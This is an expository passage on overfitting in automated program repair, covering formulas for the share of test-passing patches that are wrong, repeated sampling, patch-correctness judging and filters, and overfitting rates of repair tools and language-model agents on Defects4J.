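Neither tool produced a correct first patch for more defects with any of the larger settings than with the standard one. However, Long and Rinard had already used the standard setting on this benchmark, so it may suit these defects better than it would suit other defects.

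### A formula for the overfitting share

Let *c* be the probability that a candidate is correct, and *f* the probability that a wrong candidate passes. If correct candidates always pass, a fraction *c* of all candidates are correct and pass, while a fraction (1 − *c*)*f* are wrong and pass. The overfitting share is therefore

share = (1 − *c*)*f* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

Three invented cases show how the two quantities interact.

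| *c* | *f* | Correct, per 1,000 candidates | Wrong but passing, per 1,000 candidates | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 600 | 200 | 25% |

In the first case, the tests reject 99% of wrong candidates, but wrong patches still outnumber correct ones ten to one among those that pass. In the second, the tests accept wrong candidates at twenty times that rate, but a much smaller share of the passing patches are wrong because half of the candidates are correct. The third system proposes correct patches more often than the second, yet a larger share of its passing patches are wrong.

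Wrong patches outnumber correct ones among those that pass when *f* is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*). For *c* = 0.001, this happens if the tests accept slightly more than one in a thousand wrong candidates. If *c* is at least 0.5, wrong patches cannot outnumber correct ones, even if they all pass.

The results for SPR and Prophet fit this account. Their search spaces held tens of thousands of candidates but at most a few correct ones, so *c* was tiny. Prophet's ranking raises *c* among the candidates it tests early, and PHP's larger test suite lowers *f*. Enlarging the search space lowers *c* if it adds many wrong candidates for each correct one. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios from these experiments apply only to the tools that produced them. A language model that often writes a correct patch has a much higher *c*.

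Tests can also reject correct patches. If a correct candidate passes with probability *t*, the fraction of candidates that are correct and pass falls from *c* to *tc*. The fraction that are wrong and pass is still (1 − *c*)*f*, so the share of passing patches that are wrong rises to (1 − *c*)*f* / (*tc* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

### Three meanings of "stronger"

A repair system can be stronger because it proposes better patches, makes more attempts, or fits its patches to the tests through training or revision. These changes have different effects on the share of passing patches that overfit.

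Better proposals raise *c*. If *f* stays at 0.2, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the share of passing patches that are wrong from 17% to 12%. But *f* may change too, because it depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. In this example, the share falls only if *f* stays below 0.3.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that *f* rises with a model's ability. Across 17 models tested on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, the chance that a wrong solution passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that strong models make errors in edge cases that the tests omit, rather than on the ordinary inputs where weak models fail.

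Training or revision against the tests can raise *f* more directly. A system that sees which tests fail can correct those failures and leave other errors in place. It may also produce more correct patches, so the net effect on the share has to be measured. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o when the models revised patches against visible tests.

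Making more attempts changes neither *c* nor *f* for a given task, but it can still raise the share across a set of tasks.

### Why more attempts can raise the share

Suppose a tool keeps generating candidates for one task until something passes. If *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f* is the chance that a single candidate passes, the chance of having a correct patch after at most *N* attempts is

(*c*/*p*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

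Increasing *N* raises the second factor, the chance that at least one patch passes, without changing the first, the chance that a passing patch is correct. On a single task, a patch that passes on the hundredth attempt is therefore as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Iyengar derives a more general form of this formula for a system that picks at random among its passing candidates, and taking the first one gives the same result.

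This changes when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have 50 easy tasks with *c* = 0.5 and 50 hard tasks with *c* = 0, with wrong candidates passing 2% of the time on every task. The table shows the expected results when the tool stops at the first passing patch.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing patch | Correct | Wrong | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
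| 1 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 10.1 | 17% |
| 100 | 93.4 | 49.0 | 44.4 | 47% |

Within ten attempts, the tool has a passing patch for almost every easy task, and nearly all of these patches are correct. After that, it works almost entirely on hard tasks, where any patch that passes must be wrong. Each wrong candidate has a 2% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 34 tasks to the reported score without increasing the number correctly solved.

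The calculation assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, with the same chance of passing each time, but real attempts often repeat mistakes. At the opposite extreme, the wrong candidates for a given task would either all pass or all fail. If wrong candidates always passed on 2% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, one attempt would again give a share of 6%, but 100 attempts would reduce it to 3%. The extra attempts would solve the remaining easy tasks without producing any new wrong passes on the hard ones.

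Some evidence points towards this second pattern. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the public tests for each problem. Most problems had no wrong programs that passed, but a few had many. On SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks were not resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems. If each wrong patch had an independent 2% chance of passing, about 97% of such tasks would have had at least one pass after 175 attempts. However, those 26 tasks are a biased sample, because a hard task would count as resolved if a wrong patch passed.

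### Repeated sampling with language models

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured what happens when a language model keeps trying until its code passes the tests. It used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The models wrote functions from descriptions instead of repairing faulty programs, but the original tests determined which solutions passed, as a test suite does for a repair tool. A passing solution counted as correct if it also passed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks.

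They drew at least 200 solutions per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. Removing tasks with suspected faults in their tests left 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one model's solution wrongly converted each number to an integer as well. It passed the original tests because they used only integers, but failed when the extended tests added decimals.

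Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests. The relationship was close to linear and held across several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command. This relationship came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

Even with unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy cannot exceed the fraction of its passing solutions that are correct. For several of the models tested, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

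This result appears to conflict with Iyengar's, which came from the same collection of HumanEval solutions. Iyengar presents the rise in *f* as a replication of the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measures have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the overfitting share, which is the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong, whereas *f* is the fraction of wrong solutions that pass.

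As models improve, *f* can rise while the overfitting share falls. For example, a hypothetical weak model with *c* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.015 has an overfitting share of 12%, while a strong one with *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.31 has a share of 7%. The strong model's wrong patches are about twenty times as likely to pass, but it produces far fewer of them.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the overfitting share rose with the number of attempts. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, so after a few attempts, mainly the hard ones still lacked a passing solution. In their simplified account of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. Wrong solutions pass 25% of the time. The overfitting share is then 16% after one attempt and approaches 28% as attempts continue. By the third attempt, a new passing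 solution is more likely to be wrong than correct.

In this model, the extra attempts raise the proportion of tasks with a correct solution from 56% to 72%. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing time was free. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

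The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their tasks were much smaller than real repairs, and people had written the original tests. A repair system that writes its own tests may have a different *f*, and its tests may also reject correct patches.

### Selection among many attempts since 2024

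Later work disagrees about how well repeated sampling suits software repair. *SWE-Replay* (2026) presents it as especially suitable because running the code allows rigorous selection of valid patches. *EGSS* (2026) warns that several attempts may converge on the same plausible but wrong fix, in which case voting among them would favour that fix.

Iyengar's results suggest that the answer depends on how patches are checked. On CodeContests, where the public tests seldom accepted a wrong program, the share of problems solved on the full tests kept rising, from 2.9% with 4 units of computation to 15.3% with 256. On SWE-bench Verified, a language model, rather than tests, judged the patches, and its false rejections mattered more when there were few attempts. With a single attempt, discarding patches that the judge scored below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because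 no second patch could replace a correct one that the judge rejected. A strict threshold was worthwhile only with four or more attempts.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also used language models for selection. GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and other model calls criticised and compared the patches without access to the hidden tests. The selected patches resolved 76.4% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. Choosing a patch that passed the hidden tests whenever one existed would have resolved 79.0%.

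The gain from 67.0% to 76.4% shows that selection can raise the score without using the tests that determine it. The experiment counted every patch that passed the hidden tests as a success, so the gain does not show how many of the additional patches were correct. The 79.0% figure is more likely to count wrong patches as successes, since it gives each task eight chances to pass those tests with one.

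## How is a passing patch judged correct, and how far can the verdict be trusted?

To compute an overfitting share, researchers must first decide which passing patches are correct. For a benchmark bug, they can compare each patch with the developers' fix by reading both or by running both on new inputs. Even then, they mislabel roughly one difficult patch in ten. A developer with an open bug has no fix to compare with, and tools that screen patches without a known fix make many more mistakes.

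### Reading two patches side by side

A researcher, often one who built the repair tool, usually judges the tool's patch by reading it next to the reference patch. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, collected 638 passing patches that 14 tools had produced for Defects4J bugs, along with the labels that earlier researchers had given them. Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 matched the reference patch except for formatting and comments, so there was little to decide. The other 97 labels are open to doubt because the researchers had to judge whether different code was equivalent to the reference.

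Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, compared researchers' labels with the judgements of 35 independent professional developers. The developers assessed 189 patches from eight tools, including GenProg, Kali and Nopol, with five developers judging each patch. They could see the reference patch, the source files and the output of the failing tests. They were asked whether the generated patch was semantically equivalent to the correct one, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

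All five agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they agreed on 155. A majority chose the same label for 187, and the table compares those majority labels with the researchers' own.

| Researchers' label | Panel majority: incorrect | Panel majority: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |

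The researchers and the panel agreed on 166 of the 187 patches, or 89%. Of their 12 outright disagreements, ten were patches that the researchers accepted and the panel rejected, and two were the reverse. The overfitting share of the 187 patches is 81% by the panel's labels and between 72% and 77% by the researchers', depending on how the nine unknown patches are counted. A gap of that size matters little for a tool like GenProg, whose passing patches were nearly all wrong, but it would matter much more for a tool with an overfitting share of 20%.

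The researchers may have been lenient towards their own tools, but some of these patches were also hard to judge. The panel took longer over the patches on which it disagreed with the researchers. The panel's majority is not a final authority either, because none of its members had worked on the projects. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority on a patch and asked them to look again, without saying that they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's answer.

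Researchers disagreed about whether a patch for bug 3 of the Chart project in Defects4J was correct. The buggy program copies part of a time series but keeps the stored minimum and maximum of the whole series. Chart's developers fixed this by clearing the two stored values in the copy. Three repair tools produced a patch that recalculates them whenever the program adds an item. Arja's developers called this patch correct, DeepRepair's called it overfitting, and jGenProg's could not decide. Le and colleagues' panel also called it overfitting. Ye and colleagues later discussed the patch by email with the developers of DeepRepair and jGenProg, and they all agreed that it was correct.

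### Tests generated from the developers' fix

A program can do part of this work by looking for differential tests. Ye and colleagues did this with random testing with ground truth (RGT). Two test generators, Evosuite and Randoop, run the developers' fixed program on many inputs and record its behaviour, including any exceptions, as the expected result. RGT runs the generated tests three times on the fixed program, discards any that give inconsistent results, and runs the rest on each candidate patch. It labels a patch as overfitting if any test fails.

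With about 4.5 million tests, RGT identified 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that researchers had labelled overfitting. DiffTGen, an earlier tool that also generates inputs, identified 143. It compares only the values that the patched and fixed programs compute, so it misses other differences, such as whether a program throws an exception. In almost a third of Evosuite's failing tests, the fixed program threw an exception and the patched one did not.

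The choice of test generator mattered a lot. Evosuite alone caught 248 of the wrong patches, and Randoop alone 118. Le and colleagues had been much more pessimistic about generated tests, but they used only DiffTGen and Randoop. Each tool caught about a fifth of the 152 patches their panel had rejected, and together they caught a third.

Generated tests can expose a fault only if they reach it. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, test suites that caught a wrong patch covered on average 84% of the branches in the faulty class, compared with 51% for suites that did not. In the Closure project, whose code needs complicated inputs, RGT caught only 9 of 37 wrong patches.

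RGT also rejected 16 of the 97 patches that researchers had judged equivalent to the reference. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that ten were wrong, and the people who had labelled those ten agreed. In two of them, the repair tool CapGen had inserted the right statement, `next(pos)`, just above an `if` block instead of inside it. On some inputs, the patched program ran out of memory. Ye and colleagues think people are unlikely to notice this by reading the code.

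The other six were false alarms:

| Bug | Why the failing test did not reveal an error |
|---|---|
| Math-73 | The test set a tolerance to a negative number, which has no meaning there. |
| Lang-7 (two patches) | The patched program threw the right exception, but from a different function. |
| Math-93 | The reference patch looks up a stored value, so the results differed in the 15th decimal place. |
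| Chart-5 | The input was illegal, and the developers' version happened to return before reaching the line that failed. |
| Math-86 | The patch raised an error for an invalid number that the reference patch silently ignored. |

In the last case, the generated patch was arguably better than the developers'.

Ye and colleagues put RGT's false alarm rate at 6 in 257, or 2.3%. The rate is this low partly because 160 of those patches were copies of the reference and had no reason to fail. Researchers had originally labelled the other 97 equivalent to the reference, but 12 of them (12%) were wrong, including two that Ye and colleagues found when they checked the 81 that had passed. RGT wrongly failed 6 of the remaining 85 correct patches, or 7%.

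Passing millions of generated tests does not prove that a patch is correct. Of the 638 patches, 348 passed every test, but if the remaining labels are right, 109 of those (31%) were wrong. These were the 107 overfitting patches that RGT missed and the two that Ye and colleagues found by hand. Generated tests are therefore better at finding errors in a set of labels than at replacing the people who assign them, and Le and colleagues recommend using them in this way.

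### Formal contracts

A formal contract states what must be true when a function is called and what the function then guarantees. For the museum function, it could require an age of zero or more and guarantee a price of 5 for ages below 12 and 10 for all other valid ages. A judge with a contract doesn't need a reference patch. The contract also defines which inputs are valid. A negative age is outside the museum's contract, so nobody has to decide what the price should be. A similar condition on the tolerance in Math-73 would have prevented that false alarm.

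Wu and colleagues describe a study that checked patches against contracts. The study used Pex, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its contract, and then ran the patched methods on the inputs it found. A violation shows the patch is wrong, provided the contract is right. If the search finds nothing, the patch may still be wrong, because the search stops at a fixed limit. The programs were small and came with contracts, which most software projects lack.

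### Filters that need no developers' fix

A filter for open bugs needs some other sign that a patch is wrong, and the simplest is a crash. Opad, a tool for C programs, generates inputs and rejects a patch if the patched program crashes or misuses memory. According to Wu and colleagues, it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to SPR produced only one more correct repair. Removing a wrong patch yields a repair only if the repair tool has also generated a correct one, and SPR could not generate one for most of the defects that Long and Rinard studied.

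PATCH-SIM (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*) instead measures how much a patch changes the program's behaviour. It is based on the idea that a correct patch should change how the program behaves on failing tests but largely preserve how it behaves on passing ones. The tool compares the sequence of statements each test executes before and after the patch, and rejects the patch if the sequences for passing tests differ too much.

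For example, jKali patched a chart-drawing method that threw an exception when it had no data. The patch inserted a `return` at the top, so the method never drew anything. The tests all passed because they checked only that no exception occurred. PATCH-SIM can detect the problem because a passing test that used to run the whole method now exits it at the first line.

The original tests may not exercise the behaviour that a patch breaks, so the tool also generates new inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, so it uses a second heuristic, TEST-SIM, to classify them. The tool treats a new input as failing if its path through the faulty program is similar to that of a failing test, and as passing if the path is similar to that of a passing test.

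This heuristic would go wrong on the museum function. Ages 8 and 15 follow the same path through the faulty code, and the fifteen-year-old is wrongly charged, so TEST-SIM would treat age 8 as a failing test too. It would then count the deletion patch's removal of the child's discount as part of the repair.

In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, PATCH-SIM and TEST-SIM together rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. That sample of correct patches is small, and a filter that rejects 10% of correct patches would still keep all 29 about one time in twenty. When they tried the filter on 194 patches by human developers, it rejected 16 (8%). Wu and colleagues cite a later reassessment in which PATCH-SIM rejected 3 of 10 correct patches and 210 of 493 wrong ones.

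### Learning to recognise wrong patches

Other filters, such as ODS, learn from patches that people have labelled. ODS uses features of the code, on the assumption that patches with similar features are equally likely to be correct. *Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) gives two patches for which this assumption fails. Both reverse a null check, changing `!= null` to `== null`. This is the correct fix in one program, but in the other it guarantees a crash whenever the value is null. ODS rejected both patches. PATCH-SIM also rejected the correct one, because reversing the check sends passing tests down a different branch.

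Their own filter, PRISM, analyses the code without running it and compares what could happen before and after the patch. It describes the difference with 66 features, such as whether the patch removes a possible null-pointer error or makes a method always return the same value. From labelled examples, it learns a logical formula over these features to identify correct patches. The formula must keep a chosen proportion of the correct training patches and, subject to that, reject as many wrong ones as possible.

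Song and Oh put the correct patches first because a filter that discards them makes the repair tool worse. They added several filters to TBar, a repair tool that returns a ranked list of patches:

| Filter added to TBar | Bugs whose first patch is correct | Bugs with a correct patch anywhere in the list | Patches to review up to the first correct one, all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 37 | 142 |
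| PATCH-SIM | 22 | 28 | 84 |
| ODS | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Shibboleth | 25 | 37 | 126 |
| PRISM | 32 | 37 | 96 |

Filtering with ODS saves the most reading, but TBar then repairs fewer than half as many bugs. Across ten repair tools, PRISM raised the number of correct first patches from 176 to 185 by removing wrong patches ranked above correct ones, while PATCH-SIM lowered it to 127. These results come from PRISM's developers, and other filters have also looked good when their developers tested them.

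LLM4PatchCorrect also filters patches, by giving a language model information about each patch and having it classify the patch as correct or overfitting. The version that Williams and colleagues tested in 2026 uses StarCoder-7B, which is small by current standards, so its results are a poor guide to what newer models could do.

### What a filter's accuracy means in use

Filters often do worse in use than in the laboratory, and one reason is that correct patches are rarer there. Precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, is one minus the overfitting share, so it follows from the formula in the previous section, with the filter in place of the test suite:

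precision = π*k* / (π*k* + (1 − π)*a*)

Here π is the proportion of passing patches that are correct, *k* is the chance that the filter keeps a correct patch, and *a* is the chance that it keeps a wrong one.

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for LLM4PatchCorrect on 798 patches, 127 of them correct, from ten older repair tools. LLM4PatchCorrect kept 45% of the correct patches and rejected 87% of the wrong ones, so *k* = 0.45 and *a* = 0.13. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patches at three values of π.

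| Correct before filtering | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 225 | 65 | 78% | 66% |
| 16% (Williams and colleagues' patches) | 72 | 109 | 40% | 80% |
| 4.2% (PraPR's patches) | 19 | 125 | 13% | 85% |

The same filter has a precision of 78% on a balanced test set and 13% when correct patches are rare. Its accuracy, the proportion of all patches that it classifies correctly, rises as correct patches become rarer, because it is good at rejecting wrong patches and most patches are then wrong. In the last row, a useless filter that rejected every patch would be 96% accurate.

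The 4.2% comes from a study by Yang and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues summarise. Yang's team collected 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, a Java repair tool, and only 83 were correct. In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, 21% of the patches were correct, as were 40% of those that Ye and colleagues collected, going by the original labels. Yang's team also retested nine methods of checking patches, and found that similarity-based filters and learned classifiers did worse than they had on earlier collections.

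The rates *k* and *a* vary too, depending on which tool wrote the patches. Williams and colleagues also tested the filters on patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool built on a language model. The next table compares three of the filters, including one that judges how natural the code looks and Invalidator, which runs extra tests to expose overfitting. The last row gives the precision of accepting every patch. The naturalness filter's precision on RepairLLaMA's patches is calculated from its other two rates.

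| Filter | Older tools: correct kept | Older tools: wrong rejected | Older tools: precision | RepairLLaMA: correct kept | RepairLLaMA: wrong rejected | RepairLLaMA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator | 92% | 35% | 21% | 89% | 12% | 38% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% | 87% | 40% | 37% | 77% | 49% |
| Naturalness filter | 54% | 49% | 17% | 79% | 23% | 38% |
| Accept every patch | 100% | 0% | 16% | 100% | 0% | 37% |

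All three filters rejected a smaller share of wrong patches when a language model had written them. The drop was largest for the naturalness filter, perhaps because code from a language model tends to look natural whether or not it is correct. On RepairLLaMA's patches, only LLM4PatchCorrect did noticeably better than accepting every patch, but it also discarded almost two-thirds of the correct ones.

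### Do filters save developers any work?

A developer could also ignore the filters and read the passing patches in random order, a baseline that Petke and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, Petke's team ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions and found that a tool typically produced very few patches per bug, with a median of two after duplicates were removed. For a representative bug, a developer picking patches at random could expect to find a correct one, if there was one, after reading about two. On this view, a developer may have little to read even when a high share of the patches are wrong.

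Williams and colleagues used this as a baseline for the filters. If *K* of a bug's *N* patches are correct, the chance that *n* random choices include at least one of them is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* patches from *N*. For one bug with 8 correct patches and 21 wrong ones, a developer must read eight patches to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one. For a filter, they counted the worst case, in which the developer reads every wrong patch that the filter kept before reaching a correct one.

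The comparison covers the 45 bugs with at least one correct patch from the older tools. On 71% of these bugs, reading patches at random to 95% confidence took no more work than using the naturalness filter. The figure was 76% for LLM4PatchCorrect, 82% for Invalidator and 96% for the weakest of the five filters. The paper's abstract describes this as random selection outperforming the filters, but the percentages include ties.

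For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no filter could do better than random choice. On the other 29 bugs, the naturalness filter required reading fewer patches than random choice for 13, the same number for 7 and more for 9. The average over all 45 bugs was 8.5 patches with the naturalness filter, 9.0 with random choice and 10.4 with LLM4PatchCorrect. LLM4PatchCorrect's average was higher because it rejected every correct patch for 21 bugs, and the developer then had to go back through the full list. The best filters seem to have been about as good as chance for this purpose, and the others worse.

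The comparison also leaves out the bugs where a good filter could help most. The older tools produced passing patches for 92 bugs, and for 47 of those bugs every passing patch was wrong. A developer reading the patches for such a bug in random order has to go through the whole list to learn that none is correct. A filter that rejected the whole list would save that work. LLM4PatchCorrect rejects most wrong patches, so it may do better on these bugs than the published comparison suggests.

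Different filters also succeed on different patches. Invalidator and a similar tool that runs the program recognised 51 correct patches that both learned filters missed, while the learned filters rejected many wrong patches that the other two let through. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of filter. However, running the program is slow. Invalidator took about three minutes per patch, compared with eight seconds for LLM4PatchCorrect.

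### Does undecidability make overfitting unavoidable?

Some computer scientists see undecidability as a deeper reason why no judge is reliable. Whether two programs behave the same is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Le and colleagues point out that judging a patch against the developers' fix is a version of this question.

The standard proof starts with any program Q and a patch that first runs Q and then does exactly what the reference patch does. This patch is equivalent to the reference only if Q stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

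Al-Bataineh (2026) argues in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* that overfitting follows from this limit. Without a full specification, a test suite is only a partial guide to correct behaviour, so on this view better tools will not remove overfitting. He wants researchers to measure and explain it within that limit instead of treating it as a defect they can eliminate.

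This argument combines two different problems. One is missing information. The museum's three tests permit a child limit of either 12 or 10, so even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not work out from them which one the museum wants. This problem is unrelated to undecidability, and the remedy is to ask the museum.

Even when the intended behaviour is known, undecidability means that no single method can give the right answer for every program, but many particular programs are still easy to check. Once the museum's rule is written down, a computer could instantly settle whether a patch is correct by trying every age from 0 to 120. Even with unlimited inputs, if both versions always stop, a computer that tries the inputs one after another will eventually find any difference. If there is no difference, it may never be able to confirm that. RGT has the same limit on a smaller scale,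 since one failing test can expose a wrong patch but millions of passing tests cannot prove that a patch is correct.

The limit also cannot explain why some tools overfit more than others, because it applies equally to all of them. GenProg's passing patches were wrong far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. The tasks and judges differed, but a gap this large must come from the tools, the tests and the bugs.

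Undecidability also doesn't set a minimum for the overfitting share, because a repair tool doesn't have to return a patch for every bug. A tool that returned only patches it could prove correct against a sound specification would have an overfitting share of zero, but it would leave a bug unrepaired whenever it failed to find a proof.

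## What share of passing patches was wrong in each generation of repair tools?

On Defects4J, the share of passing patches that were wrong fell from about four in five for early search-based tools to about one in six for the latest agents. The decline was not steady, as a few tools from before 2019 already had shares between 12% and 27%, though they patched only about a tenth of the bugs. The agents' figures depend on help that a developer with an open bug can't give, and on a benchmark whose fixes have been public for years.

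### Counts on Defects4J

Papers on Java repair tools usually report how many Defects4J bugs a tool patched and how many of those it fixed correctly. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux and Martinez, 2019) collected these counts for 24 tools. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) reports them for the first agent, also called RepairAgent. The newest counts come from *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (Huang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), which introduces the agent CT-Repair. Huang and colleagues also re-ran RepairAgent and another tool, ReinFix, with CT-Repair's language model and judged all three tools' patches themselves.

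| Tool | How it proposes patches | Bugs tried | Plausible | Correct | Overfitting share | Score inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | copies and deletes statements | 224 | 27 | 5 | 81% | 9.8 |
| ARJA | evolves patches from existing code | 224 | 59 | 18 | 69% | 18.3 |
| Nopol | solves for a condition | 224 | 35 | 5 | 86% | 13.4 |
| ACS | picks conditions that programmers often use | 224 | 23 | 17 | 26% | 2.7 |
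| CapGen | picks edits that suit the surrounding code | 224 | 25 | 22 | 12% | 1.3 |
| Elixir | fills in templates | 82 | 41 | 26 | 37% | 18.3 |
| SimFix | adapts similar code, guided by past fixes | 357 | 56 | 34 | 39% | 6.2 |
| RepairAgent (GPT-3.5) | agent | 835 | 186 | 164 | 12% | 2.6 |
| RepairAgent (GPT-5.4-mini) | agent | 854 | 436 | 358 | 18% | 9.1 |
| ReinFix (GPT-5.4-mini) | agent that looks up related code and past fixes | 854 | 443 | 369 | 17% | 8.7 |
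| CT-Repair (GPT-5.4-mini) | three agents | 854 | 461 | 388 | 16% | 8.5 |
| CT-Repair (three models) | three agents | 854 | 573 | 489 | 15% | 9.8 |

The counts are numbers of bugs, so the share is the fraction of patched bugs for which the tool produced no correct patch. When a tool returns one patch per bug, this equals the share of patches that overfit.

The shares for jGenProg and Nopol are the upper ends of the ranges given earlier, which begin at 67% and 71%. For the original RepairAgent experiment, the stated total is 186 plausible patches, but the counts for individual projects add up to 177. Using 177 would lower the share of wrong patches from 12% to 7%.

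Score inflation, in the last column, does not always fall when the share of wrong patches falls. It is 9.8 points for both jGenProg and the strongest version of CT-Repair. CT-Repair passes the tests on 67% of its bugs and jGenProg on 12%, so the pass rate rose by a factor of 5.6, but inflation stayed the same because the share of passing patches that were wrong fell by the same factor.

### How the proposals changed

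jGenProg and ARJA both build patches from code already in the program. ARJA searches more efficiently, looking for patches that are short as well as patches that fail few tests. It found more than three times as many correct patches as jGenProg, but it also found nearly twice as many wrong ones. Neither tool has a strong reason to prefer a correct patch to a wrong one that passes the same tests.

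Like Nopol, ACS repairs conditions, but it searches public code on GitHub for conditions that programmers commonly write about similar variables, and it tries those first. In the museum function, this search would probably favour `age < 12` over `age == 8`. ACS patched 12 fewer bugs than Nopol, but 17 of its patches were correct, compared with 5 of Nopol's. It raised *c*, the chance in the earlier formula that a candidate is correct, and produced no patch for many bugs where it had no good candidate.

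CapGen, SimFix and Elixir narrow the search in other ways. CapGen ranks edits by how well they fit the surrounding code, SimFix allows only the kinds of edit common in past human fixes, and Elixir fills in a small set of templates. TBar, a later tool, collects many such templates. All four restrict the search to edits that resemble what a programmer might do, so fewer candidates are absurd, but they produce no patch for most bugs.

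Neural tools no longer choose from a fixed list of edits. They learn from pairs of faulty and repaired code and treat repair as translation from one to the other. General language models don't need such pairs. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two early examples. AlphaRepair blanks out the faulty code and has a model fill the gap, while ChatRepair shows the model which of its patches failed and asks again. Such models should propose correct patches more often, but Iyengar found on HumanEval that wrong code from stronger models is also more likely to pass the tests.

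Few studies measure the net effect on repair, because many comparisons list only correct patches. For instance, Bouzenia and colleagues credit ChatRepair with 162 correct Defects4J repairs and the neural tool SelfAPR with 110, but don't report how many plausible patches either tool produced. Williams and colleagues tested filters on a set of patches in which 63% of RepairLLaMA's were wrong, compared with 84% of those from the ten older tools.

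Newer general models produce a smaller share of wrong patches among those that pass. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Defects4J bugs. The models answered each prompt once and could not run anything. Two researchers inspected a sample of 812 patches and found 222 correct and 590 faulty. About 97 of the faulty patches had passed every test, so roughly 30% of the passing patches were wrong. The estimate is rough because the sampling gave extra weight to bugs with many tests.

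Only 12 of those wrong patches contained a narrow rule written for the failing test. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch for bug 17 of the Chart project, where copying an empty time series caused an error. The developers rewrote the copying method to duplicate the whole object. Claude's patch added a special case for an empty series and kept the old method for every other series. Most of the others contained more ordinary mistakes, such as a change in the wrong place, a fix to only one of several affected paths, or a badly chosen boundary.

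### What agents added

*A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) distinguishes agents from earlier language-model tools by whether the model chooses the next step. The earlier tools follow a fixed pipeline that always sends the model the same kinds of information in the same order. In an agent, the model chooses whether to read more code, search for something or test a patch, based on what it has found so far.

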